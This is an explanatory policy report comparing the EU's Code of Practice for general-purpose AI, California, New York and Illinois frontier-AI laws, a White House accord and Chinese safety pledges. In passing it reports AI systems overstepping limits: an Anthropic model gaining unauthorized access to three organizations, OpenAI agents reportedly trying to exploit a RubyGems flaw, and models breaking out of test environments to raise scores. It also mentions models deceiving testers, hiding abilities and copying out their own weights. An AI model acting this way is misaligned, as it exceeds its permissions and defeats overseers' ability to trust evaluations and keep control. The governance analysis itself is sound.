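1. Write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review it at least once a year.
2. Examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
3. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
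4. Define levels of risk, say which are acceptable, and continue developing or selling the model only if its risks are acceptable.
5. Put safeguards on the model and protect its weights against the kinds of thieves that the company says it expects.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale.
7. Report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach, for example, has a five-day limit.

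The fourth step is a promise to stop. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made it in 2025, before reviewers found that they had weakened similar promises in their own frameworks. A company can make the Code's promise and still weaken its own because the Code sets no common limit on risk. Each company decides which risks are acceptable, though it must justify its criteria and allow a margin of safety. A company could argue that a risk is acceptable because a rival has already released something as dangerous. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has to approve the competitor clauses in their own frameworks.

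The rule on outside evaluators caused a long dispute. Industry said the rule went beyond the Act, which permits internal evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text keeps the rule but lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

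The Code is also more specific than most company frameworks about who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The signatory must state in its framework who has each responsibility, and those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

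### What signing gains a company

Under the Act, a developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties until the EU has formal technical standards. The Commission has said it will judge signatories mainly by whether they follow the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that during the Code's first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they had not yet carried out all of it.

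A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. The Commission has warned that it may ask such companies more questions. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the AI Office, describes the choice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Office shares this view, the Code is the standard for everyone, and refusing to sign mostly adds paperwork.

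### Who signed and who refused

About 25 companies had signed the whole Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's first list of signatories contained no Chinese developers.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would seriously harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

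Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. He also pointed to a letter in which dozens of large European companies had asked the EU to delay the law. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow European AI or expose trade secrets.

These reasons make it hard to judge how much a company cares about safety by whether it signed. xAI accepted the most demanding safety rules and got an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, while Meta accepted none of them and got a D+. Companies' public objections were mostly about copyright, trade secrets and legal uncertainty, and very little about testing for biological weapons.

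### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

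The EU's simplification package did not delay these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as some systems for hiring or lending, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other laws already regulate. So far, Europe has given more time to companies that use AI in sensitive areas, but not to frontier developers.

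The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Companies must answer, and they risk a fine if they ignore a second request.

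In October, Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. These may be the same requests as the August ones, since her description closely matches them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed as a result, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

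By late November, the Office had publicly used only the mildest of its powers. An open letter that Uuk summarizes urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

One obstacle is staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The other is a legal question about models that are not yet on sale, the kind involved in the Hugging Face break-in. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is a product law and that there is no consensus on how the Office's powers apply before a product reaches the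 market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested checking whether companies had kept their promises under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. Those promises cover development as well as sale, so signing may have committed OpenAI and Anthropic to more than the Office could clearly demand of a company that refused to sign.

### What reaches the public

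Much of what companies produce under the Code goes only to the AI Office:

| | AI Office receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Report on each model | Full text | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | A report, by a deadline | Whatever the company or others disclose |
| Answers to information requests | Full answers | Usually nothing; Virkkunen did not name the companies in August |

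Mistral signed the whole Code but had no published framework in mid-2026. The public cannot tell whether it had given one to the Office or had no model that required one.

The Office also does not receive a report of every possible incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software library. Outside security researchers made this public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, a claim OpenAI said it could not confirm. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about it, although the company had reported the Hugging Face break-in. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*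 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Office's information comes largely from the companies themselves. The open letter complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may become its best source on matters such as the security of model weights.

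### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast of a Brussels effect for AI in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. They based it on the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, which had no special rules for general-purpose models. They thought both *de facto* and *de jure* effects were likely for parts of the law.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
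|---|---|
| Large American technology companies would follow some of the rules for high-risk AI worldwide | Too early to say, since most of these rules start in December 2027 |
| "Foundation models", now usually called general-purpose models, might also see a *de facto* effect | A few signs in safety frameworks |
| Other governments would copy parts of the law, China more probably than the United States | Several American states have similar duties for frontier developers, but their origin is disputed |
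| No "Washington effect", because American law would not be stricter than Europe's | European rules do cover more models and dangers, but European negotiators used an American order as a benchmark |

Siegmann and Anderljung expected requirements on risk management, transparency and cybersecurity to spread most readily beyond the EU, and safety frameworks everywhere do contain them. They also saw that the EU might add rules for foundation models, but they expected developers to follow European rules so that customers could build compliant products on their models. The EU instead put duties directly on the developers, and the main question became whether a safety framework that a company wrote partly to meet EU rules would also govern its models elsewhere.

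The forecast assumed that other countries would see European rules as well made. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the New York Times was describing the Act as a cautionary tale rather than a blueprint. The newspaper blamed delays, small budgets and fears about competitiveness, and reported that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate further, partly because of what it could cost if other countries did not follow. Virkkunen was meanwhile seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, against American resistance, although the Brussels effect is supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

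### Whether company practice or the Code came first

Companies published the first safety frameworks in 2023, and the first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024.

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) compares the Code's third draft, measure by measure, with passages quoted from more than a dozen companies' frameworks, model reports and similar public documents. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The drafters were mostly asking for things that several developers had already promised, which probably explains why so many companies could sign.

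The study does not show that the Code added nothing. A relevant passage in a company's framework may be much weaker than the measure it is listed beside, and the study did not assess whether companies complied. Many of the frameworks it quotes also date from February 2025, when two drafts of the Code were already public. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish by then, but they could have read the drafts first. The mapping is therefore good evidence that the main ideas came from companies, but weaker evidence that the wording of the later frameworks did.

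Even if the Code mostly repeats common practice, it can stop signatories from quietly dropping those practices and get companies that never followed them to adopt them. A race to weaken safety commitments would be harder to start if the commitments were also on file with a regulator that acted on them.

### The case for common authorship

CSIS attributes the similarity between European and American rules to "coevolution", meaning that the texts developed side by side with many of the same people involved. It doubts that the similarity comes from a Brussels effect. CSIS compared nine texts: the Code, the Seoul commitments, six state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require or recommend writing and publishing a safety framework, and assessing and reducing risks.

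Bengio campaigned for a Californian AI safety bill and began work on the Code shortly after the governor vetoed it in 2024. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto. Many of the same campaign groups, some with the same funders, worked on both the Californian and European texts, and mostly the same companies commented on every text. Defining the frontier by training compute gained influence through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued while European negotiators were working on their own chapter.

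The overlap in experts explains why the texts look alike better than it explains what companies do. Bengio can bring an idea from Sacramento to Brussels, but he has no power to make a developer in San Francisco run a test. Both accounts could be true if the same experts wrote similar rules everywhere but only the European version changed companies' behaviour, because it came with fines.

CSIS also reports that proposals to require outside evaluation met industry opposition in New York and were dropped from the final laws there and in California, although most leading American developers had agreed to a version of this requirement in Europe. This counts against the expectation that companies will lobby at home for a strict rule they already follow abroad. Perhaps the developers hoped to rely on the Code's exceptions, or thought they could still limit the requirement to Europe.

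### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The duties that appear in the Code but not in American texts best distinguish a Brussels effect from common authorship. If common authorship explains all the overlap, company policies should contain only what all the texts have in common, and specifically European duties should apply only in Europe. A Brussels effect would carry those duties into policies that apply worldwide. The changes should come soon after the Code, and first at companies that sell powerful models in Europe. If the EU later dropped a duty, companies that had adopted it only because of the EU should drop it everywhere.

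Harmful manipulation comes closest to such a test, because the Code lists it as a danger and none of the American bills in CSIS's comparison does. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, which is the same for all countries, in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but Google DeepMind had studied manipulation for years and OpenAI had tracked the related danger of persuasion since 2023, so the idea was circulating among developers long before the Code included it.

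OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its main framework but covered harmful manipulation in its document for California and the EU. Its written commitments therefore differ by jurisdiction. The practical difference may be smaller, because a company that tests a model for manipulation before selling it in Europe learns the same thing about the model it sells in Brazil. However, it might not promise Brazilians that it will act on the result.

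Other changes are harder to trace to Europe. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, but California's law covers that danger too. xAI issued a fuller framework a few weeks after signing the safety chapter, but it had also promised one at Seoul and was overdue. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices match the Code, but the company could have done so without changing any of them. OpenAI's new internal system for reporting misbehaving models came in September, soon after the Commission told developers to take incident reports seriously, but also just after the embarrassment over RubyGems.

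There is some evidence of a *de facto* effect on which dangers companies test for, but very little yet on more burdensome changes. The four risk responsibilities would be a better test of this effect than manipulation, since few companies had anything like them before the Code. If developers set up an independent assurance team to satisfy the AI Office, it would be odd for that team to ignore models sold elsewhere. But the Office holds the full frameworks that describe these arrangements, and the public summaries can leave the arrangements out.

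## American state laws and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois now legally require safety frameworks, which developers first wrote voluntarily. All three laws make large developers publish their frameworks, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, whereas under the EU's Code developers send the full framework to a regulator.

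### How SB 53 makes a company's own policy binding

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must:

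1. Publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used inside the company.
2. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.
3. Publish a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments and says how far outsiders took part.
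4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
5. Report critical safety incidents.

If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements about risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law contains no provisions for enforcement against them, as Haley Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

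The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour, and the EU could fine it hundreds of times as much. A public lawsuit accusing a company of breaking its own safety policy might hurt it more than the fine.

It is uncertain which companies the law covers. Working from public estimates in May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, but METR also lists Google and Anthropic as covered.

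### Whether the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose one developer writes that it will pause training if its security is not ready, and another writes that it will consider appropriate measures. If neither's security is ready and both carry on training, only the first has broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

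Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a more conditional one in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, since Anthropic had supported the bill and gave three other reasons for the change. But the new wording leaves the attorney general less to enforce. Under the law, a company can also weaken a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons.

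A large developer can no longer leave a topic such as internal use out of its framework. It may not materially mislead the public about whether it follows the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

Enforcement depends heavily on those employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to address opponents' objections.

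SB 53 probably makes companies more likely to keep the specific promises they have already made and less likely to make new ones. Its effect on vague frameworks depends on whether anyone makes developers write more precise ones.

### New York and Illinois

New York partly did that. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with one almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stronger terms back in. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

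The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the act, plainly copies from California's law. California's law begins with a finding that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's contains the same finding about New York. The definitions match almost word for word. The copied text was weaker than the bill it replaced, although people usually expect standards to rise when one legislature copies another. New York dropped the outside evaluation that industry had opposed and, as CSIS notes, protection for whistleblowers.

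Illinois used the same template and made it stricter. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table draws on the states' own texts, including a pre-signature version of the Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

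| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
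| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also gave an office in its financial regulator the power to write more detailed rules, and it charges large developers for the office's costs. If that office defines what "in detail" means, it could do more to discourage vague frameworks than the higher fines would.

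The Illinois auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and see the unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

METR describes this audit as procedural. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published the required reports, but does not judge whether its models are safe. ISO 14001 audits have the same limit. A company with a vague framework will also pass more easily, though the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can recommend improvements.

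The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Factory auditors recorded fewer violations under the same arrangement. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the fee to the audit's result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again.

### What happens when someone steals a model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model, but nobody has been hurt. The company is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU's Code.

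None of the three states requires a report of stolen weights unless the theft "results in death or bodily injury", because only then does each state define it as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule for emergencies also applies only to critical safety incidents. The injury requirement was probably deliberate, since the California committee records that lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

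The company must report the theft to the EU's AI Office by 6 March. The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers the theft of weights, according to METR. The company must then send the office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

Now suppose the company learns on 1 June that the thief used the model to sabotage a machine and that a worker was seriously injured.

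| Regime | Theft discovered on 1 March, nobody hurt | Injury discovered on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services by 16 June |
| New York | No report | Office in the Department of Financial Services by 4 June |
| Illinois | No report | Emergency management agency and attorney general by 4 June |
| EU Code | AI Office by 6 March | AI Office by 16 June for the injury |

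If the thief might soon hurt someone else, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. (CSIS gives Illinois's normal deadline as 15 days, but the bill and METR both give 72 hours.) The EU's 15-day deadline for serious harm to health starts when the company learns that its model was involved, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). If the worker had died, the deadline would have been ten days.

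New York and Illinois therefore have the faster deadlines for reporting the injury, but European officials would already have known about the theft for almost three months, when a warning would have been most useful. The company could also argue that the injury did not "result" from the theft, since the thief's later actions came between the two.

The states might require a report in one case even though nobody was hurt. If the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving its developer, that would count as a critical safety incident, as long as it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

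The state laws could still matter after an ordinary theft. If the company had neglected the security described in its framework, California could fine it, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor might discover the lapse. But the laws require a framework to describe security only for *unreleased* weights, so a company that does only the minimum makes no promise about protecting a model already on sale.

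A developer could report an ordinary theft to Brussels and tell Sacramento nothing, so reporting is likely to remain split by regime.

### Where nine frameworks agree and disagree

The nine texts that CSIS compared take the same approach to governing a model but differ in which models and risks they cover. Six of the texts are state bills, including California's vetoed SB 1047 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

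All nine include a published framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and all but Anthropic's proposal for legislators include security measures. Only the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments lack whistleblower protection. The newer state bills omit one of SB 1047's most controversial requirements, the ability to shut down a model completely.

The state measures differ first in who has duties. SB 1047 would have covered developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. Michigan's bill would apply to developers that spend at least $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in a year. That spending test might bring in cheaper models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could miss.

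They also set different thresholds for harm. A framework under California's law has to address only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the EU's rules, serious harm to one person, damage to the environment or a violation of fundamental rights can each count as a serious incident.

The laws mostly require what leading developers already did, so, as with the Code, the agreement is less impressive than it looks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state in their opening findings that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice". CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that matched industry practice passed.

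### The federal campaign against state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that heavy regulation would slow the United States in its race with China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill, then dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

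Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. The order did not stop large states from legislating, although it may have discouraged others.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law to override burdensome state laws. A month later, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials briefly considered requiring a government review before release, but the order they issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

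Congress had agreed on neither safety rules nor an override of state laws by the end of September. One proposal was the OpenAI-backed bill on outside evaluators. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and called consensus "elusive". Duball also reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation, despite his administration's recommendation in March.

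### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a one-page statement at a White House lunch. The statement is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord while talking to Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the lunch.

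Its four commitments are to:

1. Adopt internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. Give the staff responsible for oversight enough power to keep models from hacking or otherwise misusing technical systems.
3. Have outsiders assess these controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had earlier joined the 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul commitments.

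Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, and nobody outside the companies can enforce it, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which unions could enforce.

The original accord had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan (2026), *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By the end of 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a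 board committee meeting on compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise to be careful. They also have auditors starting work a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor in December, even if the audit then took years.

The accord looks like an attempt to forestall legislation. It followed the Hugging Face break-in and other security incidents, and it overlaps with the state laws. The idea came from a company that had refused to sign the EU's Code. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Some signatories supported legislation, however. OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress, and Anthropic had backed SB 53.

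California's law could give the accord some legal force. A company that writes one of the accord's commitments into its published framework risks a fine for breaking that commitment. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might also violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that keeps the accord out of its framework and says little about it avoids most of this legal risk.

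### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a single national law say that different state rules waste companies' money and slow American AI. CSIS makes a moderate version of this case, arguing that a federal law could reduce the burden on companies and increase trust abroad in American technology, but should build on what the states have learned. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute prefers a lighter approach. He welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

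The cost of complying with several state laws still seems modest for frontier developers. Levi and colleagues call the laws a "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that all three use the same core template. A company that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor meets the main requirements of all three. It must also file separate paperwork and pay fees in New York and Illinois. The burden would grow if a state passed a law like Michigan's bill, which defines the covered companies differently.

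Opponents fear that Congress would choose a weak rule and forbid states from setting stricter ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 is unfit to be the national standard because nobody verifies compliance. It quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

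The history of the state laws supports this fear. New York and California both dropped requirements for outside checks amid industry opposition, and a federal bill would face the same companies. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms and overrode stricter state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement and New York would lose its 72-hour deadline. People in the other 47 states would gain a rule, but they already benefit from the frameworks that companies publish for California because these usually apply to a model wherever the company sells it.

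A national law can avoid this effect if it sets a minimum and lets states add to it. All three state laws already let a company follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and Illinois also requires an equivalent independent audit. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it, however weak that law is.

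## Chinese developers' safety commitments

Most Chinese developers have not published safety frameworks of the kind that California enforces. Many have instead signed joint pledges drafted by an industry alliance under the guidance of a government ministry. The first pledge borrows heavily from the Seoul commitments but leaves out their central promise.

### The Chinese text and the Seoul text

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the signing.

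In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments. Some of the wording was identical, and he concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking one's own models to find severe dangers | Yes | Yes |
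| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Research on risks, and AI for global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable | Yes | No |
| What the company will do at a threshold, including stopping | Yes | No |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
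| Safety measures for open-source projects | No specific clause | Yes |

Most of the shared clauses predate the Seoul commitments, since American companies had made similar promises at the White House in 2023. The Chinese text omits what the Seoul commitments added, so a company could keep all the shared promises and still release a model, no matter how dangerous its tests showed it to be.

Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy, and that red lines might have looked like a return to its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Most foreign companies did not carry out the Seoul text in full, so the omission of red lines matters less than it otherwise would.

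A pledge from this alliance can also become law. Its working groups drafted recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer reports that these formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. American companies, by contrast, sometimes make promises to avoid legislation.

### The 2025 revision and the pledge on agents

Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. The new version came under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and at the time had no staff or budget of its own.

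DeepSeek did not sign this time. Its first signature may still stand, so its absence does not prove that it gave up the promises. The company doesn't seem to have lost official favor, since the state owned part of it by July 2026, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from the following year's conference.

In early February 2026, thirteen companies signed another of the alliance's pledges, this one on the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organization Concordia AI, an agent program called OpenClaw then spread quickly through China, several government agencies warned that attackers could trick it into leaking data, and the alliance began testing the cloud services that host it.

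Early that year, CAICT also tested agents that run on users' own devices. They rarely produced harmful text, but many were poor at refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT publishes its results without naming the products, so the public cannot tell whether any of the thirteen signatories made the agents that failed.

### Thresholds from a state-backed laboratory

The thresholds missing from the companies' pledge do appear in another Chinese document. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The two organizations then used it to assess seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The framework uses two lines to sort models into three zones:

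- **Green**, below the early-warning line: the developer can release the model with routine monitoring.
- **Yellow**, past the early-warning line: the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control the release.
- **Red**, past the line of intolerable risk: the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory and Concordia tested Chinese and foreign models using Inspect, a program written by Britain's AI safety institute, and found none in the red zone. These tests are better evidence of convergence than the wording of the pledge, because researchers in Shanghai ran the same kinds of tests as researchers in London.

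But the laboratory cannot make other developers follow its framework. Triolo, a China analyst at the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to examine models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. If it did examine them, it would be judging its own competitors.

### The government's framework

The government has a separate AI Safety Governance Framework. The national standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response center published version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

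The document covers nearly thirty risks, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on them out of training data. To prevent a loss of human control, it suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Its only advice on open-source models is that developers should better assess how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer find this advice unsatisfying.

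The advice on training data could have effects well beyond China, since anyone abroad who downloaded a Chinese model would get this safeguard too.

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned of models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face. It says that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. But it also criticizes closed models, because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit.

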